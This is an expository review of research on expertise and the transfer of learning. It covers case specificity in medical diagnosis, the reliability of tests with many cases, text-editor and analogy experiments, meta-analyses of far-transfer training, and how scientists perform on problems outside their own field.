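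Another study in the thesis followed people at four levels, from undergraduates to senior paediatricians, through five computer-based cases and recorded what information they asked for. Experts asked for more of the patient's history and physical examination than beginners did, but fewer laboratory tests and scans. People behaved consistently from one case to the next. History taking and physical examination were the most general parts of the process, while diagnosis depended most on the case.

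Wimmers and Fung (2008), in *The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance*, analysed an examination in which 350 third-year students each saw five patients and received scores for history taking, physical examination and communication. Skills that carried over between patients accounted for "half the explained variance". In the best-fitting model, however, these general skills were unrelated to one another, so a student who took good histories from all five patients was no more likely than anyone else to communicate well with them.

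Neither study shows that the skills doctors carry from case to case account for correct diagnoses. Wimmers and Fung's examination did not score diagnosis as a component. Asking many questions can also be a habit, and Norman reports that thoroughness in gathering data is a poor indicator of expertise. Good habits with patients are still useful, and a doctor needs the history to form any hypothesis. But a doctor can follow a sound routine with every patient and still fail to recognise the disease.

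### What experienced doctors store

After the general method failed to separate experts from novices, researchers turned to memory and borrowed the recall test from chess research. Doctors and students read a patient's case and wrote down what they remembered. The test mostly did not work. Experts often recalled no more than students, and in several studies students partway through their training recalled the most. This is probably because a chess player has to keep track of every piece, while a doctor gains little from remembering every detail about a patient. Experts seem to condense the details into a few summarising concepts. But when Wimmers gave people only laboratory data and required them to comment on each item, recall rose steadily with expertise.

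One way to describe what doctors know is the *illness script*, which Barrows and Feltovich proposed in 1987 as a story-like account of a typical case of a disease. *Scripts and Medical Diagnostic Knowledge* (Charlin, Tardif and Boshuizen, 2000) describes scripts as prestored knowledge that includes which values are acceptable or unacceptable for each illness. A script for pneumonia might run from a few days of cough to fever and pain on breathing. The fever may be mild or high, but symptoms that have lasted ten years do not fit. Scripts are therefore much like the templates of chess masters.

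Doctors also remember particular patients. In experiments on skin disease that Norman describes, residents were about 40 percent more accurate when a case resembled one they had seen earlier. These memories can also lead to mistakes. Another experiment used electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) that could fit either of two diagnoses. Half the residents first saw a heart attack in a 55-year-old banker, and the other half saw it in an 80-year-old woman. All of them later saw a tracing from a 55-year-old banker with a different problem, a block in the heart's electrical wiring. Only 23 percent of the residents who had seen the earlier banker diagnosed it correctly, compared with 46 percent of the others.

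Being a banker has no bearing on the diagnosis, and the two groups knew the same amount about hearts. The experiment shows one way scores can swing from case to case while knowledge stays the same. Every doctor has seen a different set of patients, and whichever one comes to mind can help or hurt the diagnosis. Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, treats this kind of context, including the clinical setting and the cases a doctor has seen recently, as a major reason for case specificity.

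Experienced doctors mention less basic science, such as physiology and biochemistry, than relative novices do when they explain an ordinary case. This is surprising because basic science seems the knowledge most likely to transfer between cases, since the same mechanisms underlie many diseases. Norman compares the finding to multiplication, where someone who has memorised 14 times 14 does not need the rules to work it out. The rules become useful again when someone has not memorised the answer. On very difficult kidney cases, specialists used far more basic science than novices and were much more successful.

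Basic science also helps people remember clinical facts. In an experiment by Woods, Brooks and Norman, one group learned the mechanism that linked the signs of a disease, and another learned how probable each sign was. The groups did equally well at first, but a week later the group that had learned the mechanisms was ahead by about 10 percent. The general principle seems to have helped largely by connecting specific facts, which is a more modest role than enabling people to solve new problems by itself.

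Teaching students an expert's strategy without the expert's knowledge has had disappointing results. Successful diagnosticians tend to restate symptoms in standard opposed terms, such as recurrent or acute, and large joint or small joint. When Nendaz and Bordage taught students to do this, the students used the terms much more, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. Norman concludes that students need practice with feedback on many examples, presented in a well-chosen order.

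### How many cases a fair test needs

Case specificity makes short tests untrustworthy, whatever its cause. Psychologists measure this problem with *reliability*, the correlation between people's scores on a test and their scores on another test of the same length with new cases. A reliability of 1 means that the second test would rank everyone exactly as the first did. Examiners often want a reliability of at least 0.8 before making an important decision about one person.

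Reliability rises with the number of cases, by a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Think of the score on each case as the sum of a general part, which a person brings to every case, and a specific part, which differs each time for whatever reason. If the correlation between two single cases is *r*, the general part makes up a share *r* of the variance in one score and the specific part makes up the remaining 1 − *r*. Now add up the scores on *n* cases. The general parts all point the same way for any one person, so their variance grows with *n*². The specific parts partly cancel, and their variance grows only with *n*. The general share of the total, which is the reliability, is

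$$R = \frac{n^2 r}{n^2 r + n(1-r)} = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With a correlation of 0.2, 16 cases give 3.2/4 = 0.8. With a correlation of 0.1, reaching 0.8 takes 36 cases (3.6/4.5).

| Number of cases | Reliability if *r* = 0.1 | Reliability if *r* = 0.2 | Reliability if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

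Real examinations can be less reliable than those in the table. In the 2006 Canadian study, Norman and colleagues estimated reliabilities of only 0.54 to 0.58, so the correlation between two of those short cases was a few hundredths at most. The students were all about to graduate, and this kind of selection lowers correlations, as it did for Ana and Ben. With testing time fixed, two or three questions per case worked best.

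The formula also implies that doctors have some general competence, although the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 are often misread as showing none. If there were none, *r* would be zero and no number of cases would help. With *r* at 0.2, a long enough test separates stronger from weaker doctors quite well. Eva accepts that some people are better diagnosticians than others, and compares diagnosis to reading. In a study by Levy and Hinchley that used eleven reading tests, good readers did better on average, yet 56 percent of them had a deficit on at least one test, and 58 percent of poor readers showed superior skill on at least one. The formula does not show what the general competence consists of. A doctor who has simply learned more medicine, one disease at a time, would also score higher across cases.

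Norman and Eva both want examiners to use many short problems instead of one or two examined in depth. Eva calls this a "multiple biopsy" approach and argues that it applies to every domain, since in all of them success on one problem may not predict success on the next. A hiring committee that sets a chemist one laboratory problem, or an evaluator who watches an AI system carry out three research tasks, learns mostly about performance on those tasks. More tasks help only if they cover the whole range of work the tester wants to judge. An examiner who uses sixteen heart cases can reliably measure a doctor's skill with heart disease and still learn little about that doctor's skill with kidney disease.

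## How learning in one subject helps in another

A heart specialist treating a kidney patient still knows how to take a history and how the two organs affect each other. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why someone who has studied one subject might do better in another. The subjects may share knowledge or skills, or an old problem may suggest the answer to a new one. Study may strengthen the mind as a whole, or some people may learn everything faster. Earlier study may also make a new subject easier to learn, even if it doesn't help at first.

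### Shared parts

Many educators long believed in formal discipline, an idea that goes back to Plato. They thought that subjects such as Latin and mathematics strengthen the mind as exercise strengthens a muscle, and so help with everything else. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) trained people on narrow tasks, such as marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and tested them on similar tasks before and after. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They got better at judging rectangles but improved less on other shapes.

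Skill was uneven even within the trained task. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres on areas of 41 square centimetres, but only 3.1 on areas of 42. That person made only about ten guesses at each size, so one such gap is weak evidence, but there were more large gaps across the series than chance would easily produce.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves performance at another only where the two tasks contain identical elements. For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can judge the area of a triangle by comparing it with that rectangle, so the remembered rectangle is an element of both tasks. On this theory, learning Latin makes French easier because many of the words are alike, but it does not improve logic in general.

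It is difficult to decide what counts as an element. As the National Academies chapter points out, a researcher who observes transfer and then infers which elements caused it is reasoning in a circle. The theory makes predictions only if someone lists the elements beforehand.

Singley and Anderson described a skill as a set of if-then rules in *The transfer of text-editing skill* (1985) and in a 1989 book. One such rule is "if the next correction is on a lower line, then move down one line". Two tasks share a rule when it works in both, and the proportion of shared rules predicts how much learning one task helps with the other.

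Suppose correcting a word in a new text editor takes eight rules, and a typist already knows six of them from her old editor. Counting the rules gives a predicted transfer of 6/8, or 75 percent. But she uses some rules more often than others. If one of the two new rules is for moving down a line, and the correction is five lines down, she uses that rule five times and the other seven once each. Rules she already knows account for 6 of those 12 uses, so the predicted transfer falls to 50 percent.

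Singley and Anderson wrote 107 rules that could simulate the use of all three text editors in their experiment with typists, and calculated transfer using a weighted measure. Taatgen compares their predictions with the experimental results and with the predictions of his own later model.

| What the typist was planning | Switch | Predicted from shared rules | Measured | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
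| Moving to a line | ED to EDT | 68% | 87% | 81% |
| Moving to a line | EDT to ED | 75% | 91% | 90% |
| Moving to a line | Line editor to Emacs | 39% | 61% | 66% |
| Editing a line | ED to EDT | 90% | 105% | 90% |
| Editing a line | EDT to ED | 85% | 99% | 92% |
| Editing a line | Line editor to Emacs | 27% | 62% | 57% |

Counting shared rules correctly predicted that transfer between the two line editors would be much higher than transfer to Emacs. But every prediction was too low, by 14 to 19 points between the line editors and by 22 and 35 points for Emacs. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports a successful test of rule counting by other researchers, on two screen editors that differed only in whether the user typed the action or its object first.

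Taatgen thinks the predictions were too low because the rules were too large. Each of the three editors has its own keystroke for deleting a line, so the deletion rules may count as three different rules even though only the keystroke differs. He splits each rule into a general pattern and the details that fill it, and lets a learner reuse the pattern. His model fits the data better than the rule count does in five of the six rows and ties with it in the other, but he already knew the 1985 results when he built it.

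The same idea can link tasks that have no content in common. To count from 2 to 5, a person starts with 2, recalls the next number, and checks whether it is 5. To decide whether a canary is an animal, a person starts with "canary", recalls that a canary is a bird, checks whether that answers the question, and then recalls that a bird is an animal. Taatgen's program learned the second task faster after learning the first. This is a simulation, so it does not show that counting practice helps people with the second task.

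### What shared parts leave behind

Practice can also produce knowledge that has no use anywhere else, as with the chess openings. The National Academies chapter describes an experiment by Logan and Klapp in which people checked sums such as A + 2 = C, where the number means steps along the alphabet. At first each extra step added about half a second, because people counted through the letters. After 12 sessions of nearly 500 sums, each step added less than a twentieth of a second. Then the experimenters switched to ten new letters, and people were almost as slow as when they started. The practice sums used only ten letters and four numbers, which made 40 different sums, and people had memorised the answers.

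Transfer can also be complete between tasks that look very different. In another experiment in the same chapter, MacKay asked people who spoke English and German to repeat a sentence 12 times, as fast as they could, and then to say it in the other language. They said the translation just as fast, although their mouths had to make entirely different movements. MacKay's explanation is that they had already practised the movements of both languages for years, so only the meaning of the sentence was new, and that was the same in both languages. If he is right, transfer depends both on what the two tasks share and on whether the learner has already mastered the parts they don't share.

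Learning one programming language can help students understand the ideas in another without helping them much to write code in it. *Transfer of Skills Among Programming Languages* (Anderson, 1995) summarises five years of studies on LISP, Prolog and Pascal, three languages with very different notation. Knowing one of them made students little or no faster or more accurate at writing code in another. However, students who moved from Prolog to LISP read the LISP textbook much faster, with the gain limited to passages about ideas that both languages use, such as variables and lists.

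After solving a problem in one programming language, experienced programmers needed less time to plan a solution in a second language, but no less time to write the code. They also tended to reuse the first method even when a different one suited the second language better.

Anderson explains this by distinguishing facts, which people can state, from practised skills, which they carry out without thinking. Practised skills are faster to use than facts, but they help only with tasks that follow the same rules, while facts help with many kinds of task. He believes this is also true of mathematical problem solving. If it is true of laboratory science too, a chemist who moves into biology should follow the lectures fairly soon but remain clumsy at lab work for much longer.

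Even within one subject, skill in judging work does not guarantee skill in producing it. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes a study by Kessler in which some people practised working out what LISP code does and others practised writing it. Each group was much better at what it had practised. A later study by Pennington and colleagues found the same asymmetry but also some transfer between the two skills. In an experiment cited in the National Academies chapter, people trained to recognise correct flight paths became better at recognising them but not at producing them. Someone who has learned to read a field's papers critically may therefore still be unable to do its experiments.

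### Analogy

When two tasks share a rule, learning it in one can help people with the other even if they never notice that the tasks are alike. When people reason by analogy, they remember an old problem, see how its parts match those of a new one, and adapt the old solution.

In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave students a problem about a surgeon who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to do this would also burn the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would not harm the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it have mines that a large force would set off, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive together.

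Only about 10 percent of students solved the surgeon's problem unaided, about 30 percent solved it after reading the story, and about 75 percent solved it when the experimenters also hinted that the story might help. So the story could help about 65 more students in every hundred, but only about 20 of them thought to use it on their own.

Most students could match the two problems and adapt the solution, but they failed at the first step, remembering the story when they needed it, probably because nothing about a tumour brings an army to mind. Gick and Holyoak later found that students who had compared two stories with the same solution were more likely to use it unprompted, presumably because comparing them draws attention to what the stories share. The physics doctoral students who sorted problems by their underlying law might also find the right old problem more easily, although the sorting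 study did not test this.

Ordinary teaching rarely trains this first step. Charney and Reder, cited in the National Academies chapter, argue that knowing when to use a procedure is part of the skill. Students do not practise that part if their lessons always make it obvious which procedure to use. In a chapter of exercises on conservation of energy, for example, students know from the title which law to apply.

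People may also use a similarity without being aware of it. Taatgen describes a study by Day and Goldstone (2011) in which people learned to control a ball swinging between two elastic bands, then tried to keep a city's population stable. The tasks shared an underlying principle, and practice with the ball helped people with the second task. Day and Goldstone think that people reused parts of their mental picture of the ball without comparing the two tasks.

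Transfer by analogy can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Miriam Bassok and Holyoak showed this in 1989 with a topic from school algebra and one from school physics that use the same mathematics. Someone who saves 5 dollars in the first week, and 3 dollars more each week than the week before, saves 5 + 9 × 3 = 32 dollars in the tenth week. A car travelling at 5 metres per second that gains 3 metres per second every second is travelling at 32 metres per second after nine seconds. About seven in ten students who had learned the algebra used it on the physics problems without prompting, but only about one in ten who had learned the physics used it on the algebra problems.

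A likely reason is that algebra lessons apply the method to savings, rows of seats and many other things, so students learn that the situation does not matter. Physics lessons always tie it to speed and time, so students learn it as a fact about motion. No single figure can therefore describe transfer between algebra and physics. This also suggests that methods learned in abstract form, such as those of mathematics or statistics, should transfer to other fields more than methods learned only with particular materials.

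Even a successful analogy supplies only an idea for a solution. The students who thought of the converging rays could not have treated a patient, because that takes knowledge of anatomy, equipment and doses, which the fortress story did not teach.

### Training the mind in general

Belief in formal discipline survived Thorndike's experiments. Many parents and schools still hope that chess or music will make children cleverer, and companies sell computer exercises on the same promise. Some evidence appears to support this hope. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled earlier studies and found that chess players scored half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, which puts the average chess player above about 69 percent of non-players. Stronger players also scored higher than weaker ones.

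Chess players could reason better than other people even if playing chess does not improve reasoning. Suppose 100 children who reason well and 100 who reason less well join a school chess club. A year later, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second still play. Three quarters of the remaining players reason well, compared with half of the children who joined, even though chess has not improved anyone's reasoning.

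To separate the two explanations, researchers give lessons to some children and compare them with others who get none. Children may try harder on the next test because they are excited by a new activity or expect to improve. A good study therefore gives the comparison group some other new and engaging activity, which makes it an *active control group*. Sala and Gobet found that most of the benefit disappeared in studies with active control groups. The table gives the average benefit in standard deviations.

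| Training | Tested on | Compared with a passive group | Compared with an active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Other mental and school skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working-memory exercises | Other mental and school skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working-memory exercises | Other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People who practised it improved more on similar memory tasks than both kinds of comparison group did, so the method can detect transfer when it occurs.

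Two years later, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 people in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*. Across all ages, working-memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. They improved more distant skills, such as reasoning and language, by 0.12 in the raw data. That effect fell to 0.01 when the researchers kept only studies with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones. When the researchers added music, chess, video games and exercise games, the corrected effect on distant skills was zero. The results varied between programmes no more than chance would produce.

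The early enthusiasm probably came from small studies. According to Sala and colleagues, a typical study had about 20 people per group, but reliably detecting a plausible benefit of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 per group. Such a small study can reach statistical significance only if it happens to overestimate the benefit, and journals are most likely to publish those studies.

The evidence on chess is thinner than the overall result suggests. Of the 24 chess studies in an earlier review, 18 failed the researchers' standards, for example because the children had chosen to play or had not been tested beforehand. Three more studies brought the total to nine, but only three of the nine had active control groups. Together, those three showed a benefit of 0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.25, so on their own they can't rule out a small benefit. The better reason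 to doubt one is that other kinds of training, which have many more good studies, show the same pattern.

The finding is most open to dispute in music. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the data behind a 2020 meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and found that some of the active control groups had practised the skill being tested. In some studies, for instance, one group of children took music lessons while the other practised picking out the sounds in words, and then both took a test of that skill. If the music group did equally well, that would be evidence for transfer, but the meta-analysis counted equal scores as zero benefit.

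Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 such comparisons, then studies without a test beforehand and a few outliers, and estimated the benefit of music at 0.23 standard deviations. That would be three or four points on an IQ test, whose standard deviation is 15.

Bigand and Tillmann make a good objection to the unequal comparisons, but their estimate is less convincing. After they removed the 21 comparisons, 144 of the remaining 233 results came from studies without active control groups, which are the most likely to overstate the benefit. They found no statistically significant difference between studies with and without active control groups, and they accept that new and better-controlled experiments are necessary. A small benefit from music remains possible.

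Sala and colleagues go beyond their data when they call the lack of generalisation an invariant of human cognition. They studied training programmes meant to improve the mind in general, most of them short. Typists who carry a skill from one text editor to another, and students who use algebra in physics, are also generalising from training. Schooling may be an exception even for general ability. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of school raises IQ scores by one to five points. But school teaches reading, arithmetic and many other skills that help on the tests, so the gain could come from those specific skills and not from greater general ability.

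The results are also a problem for Taatgen's theory. He uses it to explain why training in working memory or task switching improves other skills, and his model reproduces the gains reported in some experiments. If those gains came from weak comparison groups and selective publication, the model reproduces an effect that training does not have.

### General ability

People differ in general ability, and the differences matter in every subject, though training may do little to raise it. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Scores on almost all mental tests show the same pattern. The *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation these scores share, and psychologists usually call a person's position on it general cognitive ability. Differences in this ability, rather than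 transfer, could explain why some people excel in several fields. Sala and colleagues suggest that such people acquire knowledge faster, so they do well in whatever they take up.

Most of the evidence on how much general ability matters in adult work comes from employers. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research and estimated that general ability correlates 0.51 with job performance and 0.56 with success in job training. The training figure fits the idea that ability helps people learn. For decades psychologists cited both figures as among the most secure results in their field.

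More recent estimates are much lower because they use a smaller statistical correction. A company can compare test scores with job performance only among the people it hired. Selection of this kind lowers a correlation, as it did for Ana and Ben, so researchers adjust it upwards. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had adjusted far too much. In many of the studies, companies had tested existing employees and had not used the test to hire anyone, so there was little to correct. Their revised correlation was 0.31. A later review by Sackett's group, which used only data from this century, found a correlation of about 0.22.

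If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 implies that about 67 of every 100 workers with above-average scores also perform above average. At 0.31 the number is 60, and at 0.22 it is 57, compared with 50 if scores and performance were unrelated. General ability predicts performance to some degree in nearly every job, which few other measures do. But an employer who chooses between two applicants by test score alone will often pick the one who would perform worse.

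Scientific research may depend on ability more than the average job does, and older analyses found that ability correlated more strongly with performance in more complex jobs. But selection for ability should again lower the correlation among scientists. Either way, an able person learns a new field faster but still has to learn it.

### Learning the next subject faster

All the experiments described so far, apart from Anderson's measurements of reading time, tested people on what they could already do. Thorndike and Woodworth recognized the limits of such tests in 1901, warning that training in one task might not improve performance on another but might still help people improve at it faster.

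In most transfer experiments, people solve a new problem alone, with no books, no colleagues and no second attempt. In 1999 John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz called this sequestered problem solving, after the practice of isolating a jury. They argued that much of the value of education lies in what they called preparation for future learning, and that researchers should measure how well people learn something new when they have the means to do so.

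One study asked fifth-grade pupils and college students to devise a plan to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups produced poor plans, so by the usual measure the college students' extra years of education had not transferred. The researchers then asked what each group would want to find out. The children asked how big eagles are and what they eat, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports them, which is a much better starting point for studying the problem.

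This example cannot show that education made the difference, because the college students were also older and had got into college. A later experiment by Schwartz and Taylor Martin deals with that problem. Some ninth-grade pupils tried to invent their own way of comparing scores from different distributions, while others learned a standard method and practised it. All of them later took a test, which for half of each group included a worked example explaining how to solve a harder problem further on. The two groups did about equally well on the harder problem without the worked example, but with it, the pupils who had tried to invent a method did much better than the others. An ordinary test, which gives pupils nothing to learn from, would have missed this benefit.

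On a smaller scale, the typists who switched between line editors began with a slight disadvantage that was gone by the next day. A transfer percentage from the first day alone would have understated how much their earlier practice helped. It would understate transfer even more for a scientist, who has years to learn a new field and colleagues to ask.

Anyone who sees a disappointing test result can claim that the benefit will appear later, but few researchers have tested this claim by measuring the later learning and comparing it with that of a group of similar ability. The groups must be similar in ability because more able people learn faster whatever they studied before.

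### Why researchers disagree about what is far

Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions of transfer help explain why careful people read this evidence so differently. Three concern what transfers. The first is whether people learned a fixed procedure or a general principle. The second is whether researchers measure speed, accuracy or choice of method. The third is whether the test requires people only to carry out what they learned, or also to recall it and recognise that it applies. The other six describe the setting, which may differ between learning and testing in subject, place, time, purpose, social situation and form (such as writing or speech).

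Applying the story of the general to the medical problem counts as far transfer because warfare and medicine are different subjects. But students read both in the same room, minutes apart, on paper, as part of the same kind of exercise, so by every other feature of the setting it was near transfer. The hint changed only what students had to remember for themselves, and it raised success from about 30 percent to about 75 percent. The experiment can therefore be cited as evidence for or against transfer, depending on which figure is used.

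Researchers also draw the line between near and far transfer in different places. Taatgen calls transfer far when two tasks differ in specific content, even if they share a structure. Sala and colleagues call it far when two subjects are weakly related or unrelated. By Taatgen's definition, transfer from the counting task to the canary task is far, and his theory predicts it. The dispute over music is partly about where to draw this line. Practising the sounds of words and then taking a test on them is near transfer, while going from music to the same test is far transfer. A meta-analysis that groups the two together will underestimate the effect of music.

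Time is the dimension researchers have studied least. Sala and colleagues measured all their effects immediately after training, because too few studies had tested people again later. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what remains of a skill, or what develops from it, years after someone has learned it.

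## How scientists perform on problems outside their field

Most transfer experiments last days or weeks, but scientists train for years. Some psychologists have therefore given professional scientists a problem from another field. They compared the scientists' work with that of students to see what research training adds, and with that of specialists to see what outsiders lack.

### Planning without the facts

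In 1983 the psychologists Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and to say how they would improve harvests after several poor years. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialised in another region, such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

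According to Schunn and Anderson, both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few broad solutions. The chemists, like the undergraduates, spent little time defining the problem and proposed many concrete solutions. A broad solution might be to change what farmers earn from a good harvest, and a concrete one to send them more fertiliser.

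Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. The other political scientists knew how to approach a policy problem, but their arguments were as short as the chemists' and the students', presumably because they knew too little about Soviet farming.

The chemists' results are harder to interpret. Training in chemistry may not teach people to analyse a policy problem, but Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the skill and been unable to use it without some knowledge of the subject. The problem also required no experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how a chemist would do in another laboratory science.

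In *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (1990), the Dutch psychologist Jan Maarten Schraagen asked participants to design a study to find out what exactly people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. They were told that the manufacturer had received complaints about the taste, and that the study also had to include Pepsi and a house brand. They thought aloud as they worked. Four of them had at least ten years' experience of experiments on taste and the other senses. Three had just as much experience of designing experiments, but in other areas of psychology. The rest were three graduate students and nine undergraduates.

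The experienced outsiders worked much as the specialists did. Both groups first made sense of the problem, then chose a standard type of study, then filled in the details and checked them for sources of error. They sometimes went back a step but rarely jumped around. The undergraduates moved between these activities in an order that Schraagen could not distinguish from a random one. They also stopped after about 5 minutes and one design. The outsiders worked for 13 minutes and produced three designs, and the specialists worked for 14 minutes and produced about four.

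The outsiders also drew on their own research. One had recently studied how people perceive highways and knew a method that places similar things close together on a map. He proposed mapping soft drinks the same way. Many undergraduates thought of a television advertisement in which people chose between colas. The advertisement was a misleading model because the manufacturer wanted to know what people taste, not which drink they prefer.

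One of the outsiders' strategies was to imagine running the study step by step and stop whenever something might go wrong. They did this an average of 3.3 times each, compared with 3.0 for the graduate students and 0.5 for both the specialists and the undergraduates. Schraagen thought the specialists didn't need the strategy because they already knew how such studies go, and the undergraduates knew too little to use it. Schunn and Anderson later listed it as a strategy that both expert groups shared, but Schraagen's counts contradict this.

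Outsiders using the strategy could find a problem without being able to solve it. One imagined a person drinking one cola and then another, and realised that the first taste might affect the second. He considered having the person eat some bread, wait a minute or drink something neutral in between, but he didn't choose one because, he said, "I am not an expert in that area."

*How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the outsiders' solutions were considerably worse than the specialists'. Schraagen concluded that the outsiders' reasoning kept its form but suffered in content. Schunn and Anderson add that other taste specialists rated the solutions, and that the outsiders' designs were perfectly logical but unlikely to work for various practical reasons.

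With groups of only three and four people, one unusual person could shift the averages a lot. Specialists may also give higher ratings to designs like their own. Still, specialists are best placed to notice practical faults in an experiment.

### Which research skills were general

Neither of these experiments let people learn from results, as scientists do. Schunn and Anderson built a computer program that did, using a problem about memory. People remember a list of words better if they study it on Monday and again on Thursday than if they study it twice in a row. Psychologists call this the spacing effect, and nobody had established its cause.

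Participants read two theories of why people remember words better when study sessions are spaced apart. In the first theory, each session links the words to the surroundings and mood at the time. Sessions that are far apart link them to more varied surroundings, so the surroundings during the test are more likely to match one of them. In the second, the mind forgets things at a rate that depends on how soon it expects to need them again. Something that comes back after a long gap may be needed after another long gap, so the mind keeps it longer.

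Participants had up to 40 minutes and could vary six things, including the number of study sessions, the gap between them, the surroundings, the delay before the test and the kind of test. They predicted the results of each experiment they designed, and the program then calculated results from a formula based on earlier research. Changing the surroundings between study sessions had no effect in the formula, so the theory about surroundings was false. The other theory was roughly right but did not fit every result.

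All four memory researchers and all six other psychologists mentioned the theories when they designed their first experiment. Nine of the 14 undergraduates with stronger mathematics scores (64 percent) mentioned them at some point, as did one of the 16 with weaker scores (6 percent). The students who ignored the theories mostly varied the number of study sessions, which was the setting in the top left corner of the screen.

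Schunn and Anderson decided in advance which skills should be general. They wrote each skill as an if-then rule, as in the shared-rule theory of transfer, and called it general if it seemed to apply in other sciences and needed no facts about memory. Several skills concern interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. In their task, for example, the gap between study sessions mattered more when the test came later.

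| Skill | Expected to be | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design experiments to test the theories | General | All professors did; 64% of stronger and 6% of weaker students |
| Keep experiments simple | General | The outside psychologists did; the memory researchers and students ran larger ones |
| Choose sensible values to compare | General | Professors never broke the rules of thumb; students often did |
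| Keep other settings the same between experiments | General | Professors and stronger students did about equally well; weaker students did worse |
| Predict the broad form of an interaction, not exact sizes | General | Both groups of professors did this more than students |
| Relate results to the theories | General | All professors did; many students did not |
| Support conclusions with evidence | General | All professors did; 39% of stronger and 33% of weaker students relied only on opinion about at least one theory |
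| Recognise the effect of a single factor | General | 94% correct for memory researchers, 82% for other psychologists, 78% and 73% for students; no significant difference |
| Recognise interactions | General | Both groups of professors did equally well, and better than students |
| Ignore small random variation | General | Professors almost never mistook it for an interaction; students often did |
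| Know which factors are likely to interact | Specific | Memory researchers varied the kind of memory test more often than anyone else |
| Choose values that suit the field | Specific | Memory researchers always did; all other groups often failed to |
| Avoid settings where nearly everyone remembers everything or nothing | Specific | No memory researcher failed; 17% of other psychologists, 14% of stronger and 25% of weaker students did; no significant difference |

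On the ten general skills, the two groups of professors, memory researchers and psychologists from outside that field, did about equally well and far better than the students. On the three specific skills, the memory researchers did far better than the outside psychologists, who did no better than the students.

Domain-specific skills affected the final answers. All four memory researchers rejected the false theory, while far fewer people in the other groups did. The memory researchers also needed fewer experiments, an average of 2.8 versus 4.8 for the other psychologists, because they could vary several factors at once and still understand the results. The other psychologists kept their experiments small, a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know what to expect.

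Schunn and Anderson use these results to argue against the view, common in research on chess, that expertise consists mainly of patterns learned over thousands of hours. They say that because nobody has solved the problems scientists work on, scientists can rely less on recognition than chess players do and need general skills more. But they accept that scientists also need to know the theories and earlier experiments in their field, which the study's task hardly tested.

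The evidence that outsiders kept all the general skills is weaker than it looks. If all four memory researchers had some skill and only three of the six other psychologists did, the p-value would be 0.2, just missing even the lenient threshold that Schunn and Anderson used.

Schunn and Anderson conclude that general reasoning ability does not explain the professors' lead over the students, because the stronger students did only slightly better than the weaker ones across the ten skills. But the stronger students did much better on the most basic skill, using the theories at all. This gap may partly reflect what they were studying, since six of the 14 stronger students were in computer science, engineering or mathematics, compared with one of the 16 weaker ones. So some of the professors' advantage could come from ability or early education rather than research experience.

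The outsiders were still psychologists. Schunn and Anderson defend the comparison by arguing that social psychologists and memory researchers go to different conferences, publish in different journals and often use different methods. But the two groups share many habits that a physicist might not have, such as how they analyse data.

### Scientists from more distant fields

Harrison and Schunn (2004), in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills*, tested fields that are further apart. They gave two problems to 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in industrial psychology and 33 undergraduates. One was to find out how six water conditions, such as temperature and acidity, affect a bacterium that causes sores on fish. The other was to find out how six characteristics of managers affect the objectivity of employee appraisals. Each graduate student worked on one problem inside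 their field and one outside it, so the researchers could compare each student's performance on the two.

The graduate students did better than the undergraduates on both problems. They tested a wider range of values and were better at avoiding confounds, changing an average of 1.23 variables between experiments compared with 1.42 for the undergraduates. More of them used their notes to keep track of hypotheses, 46 percent inside their field and 36 percent outside it, compared with 20 percent of the undergraduates. The graduate students' work inside and outside their own field did not differ significantly on any measure.

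This is better evidence than the earlier experiments provide that general methods transfer, because biology and industrial psychology have little in common. But the problems made transfer easy. Harrison and Schunn gave both problems the same structure and supplied the list of six factors, so nobody had to work out what might affect bacteria or managers. A biologist with no idea why an appraisal might be unfair could still test each factor in turn. The graduate students were also not true specialists after two or more years of study. Their conclusions were better than the undergraduates' but equally poor in both fields.

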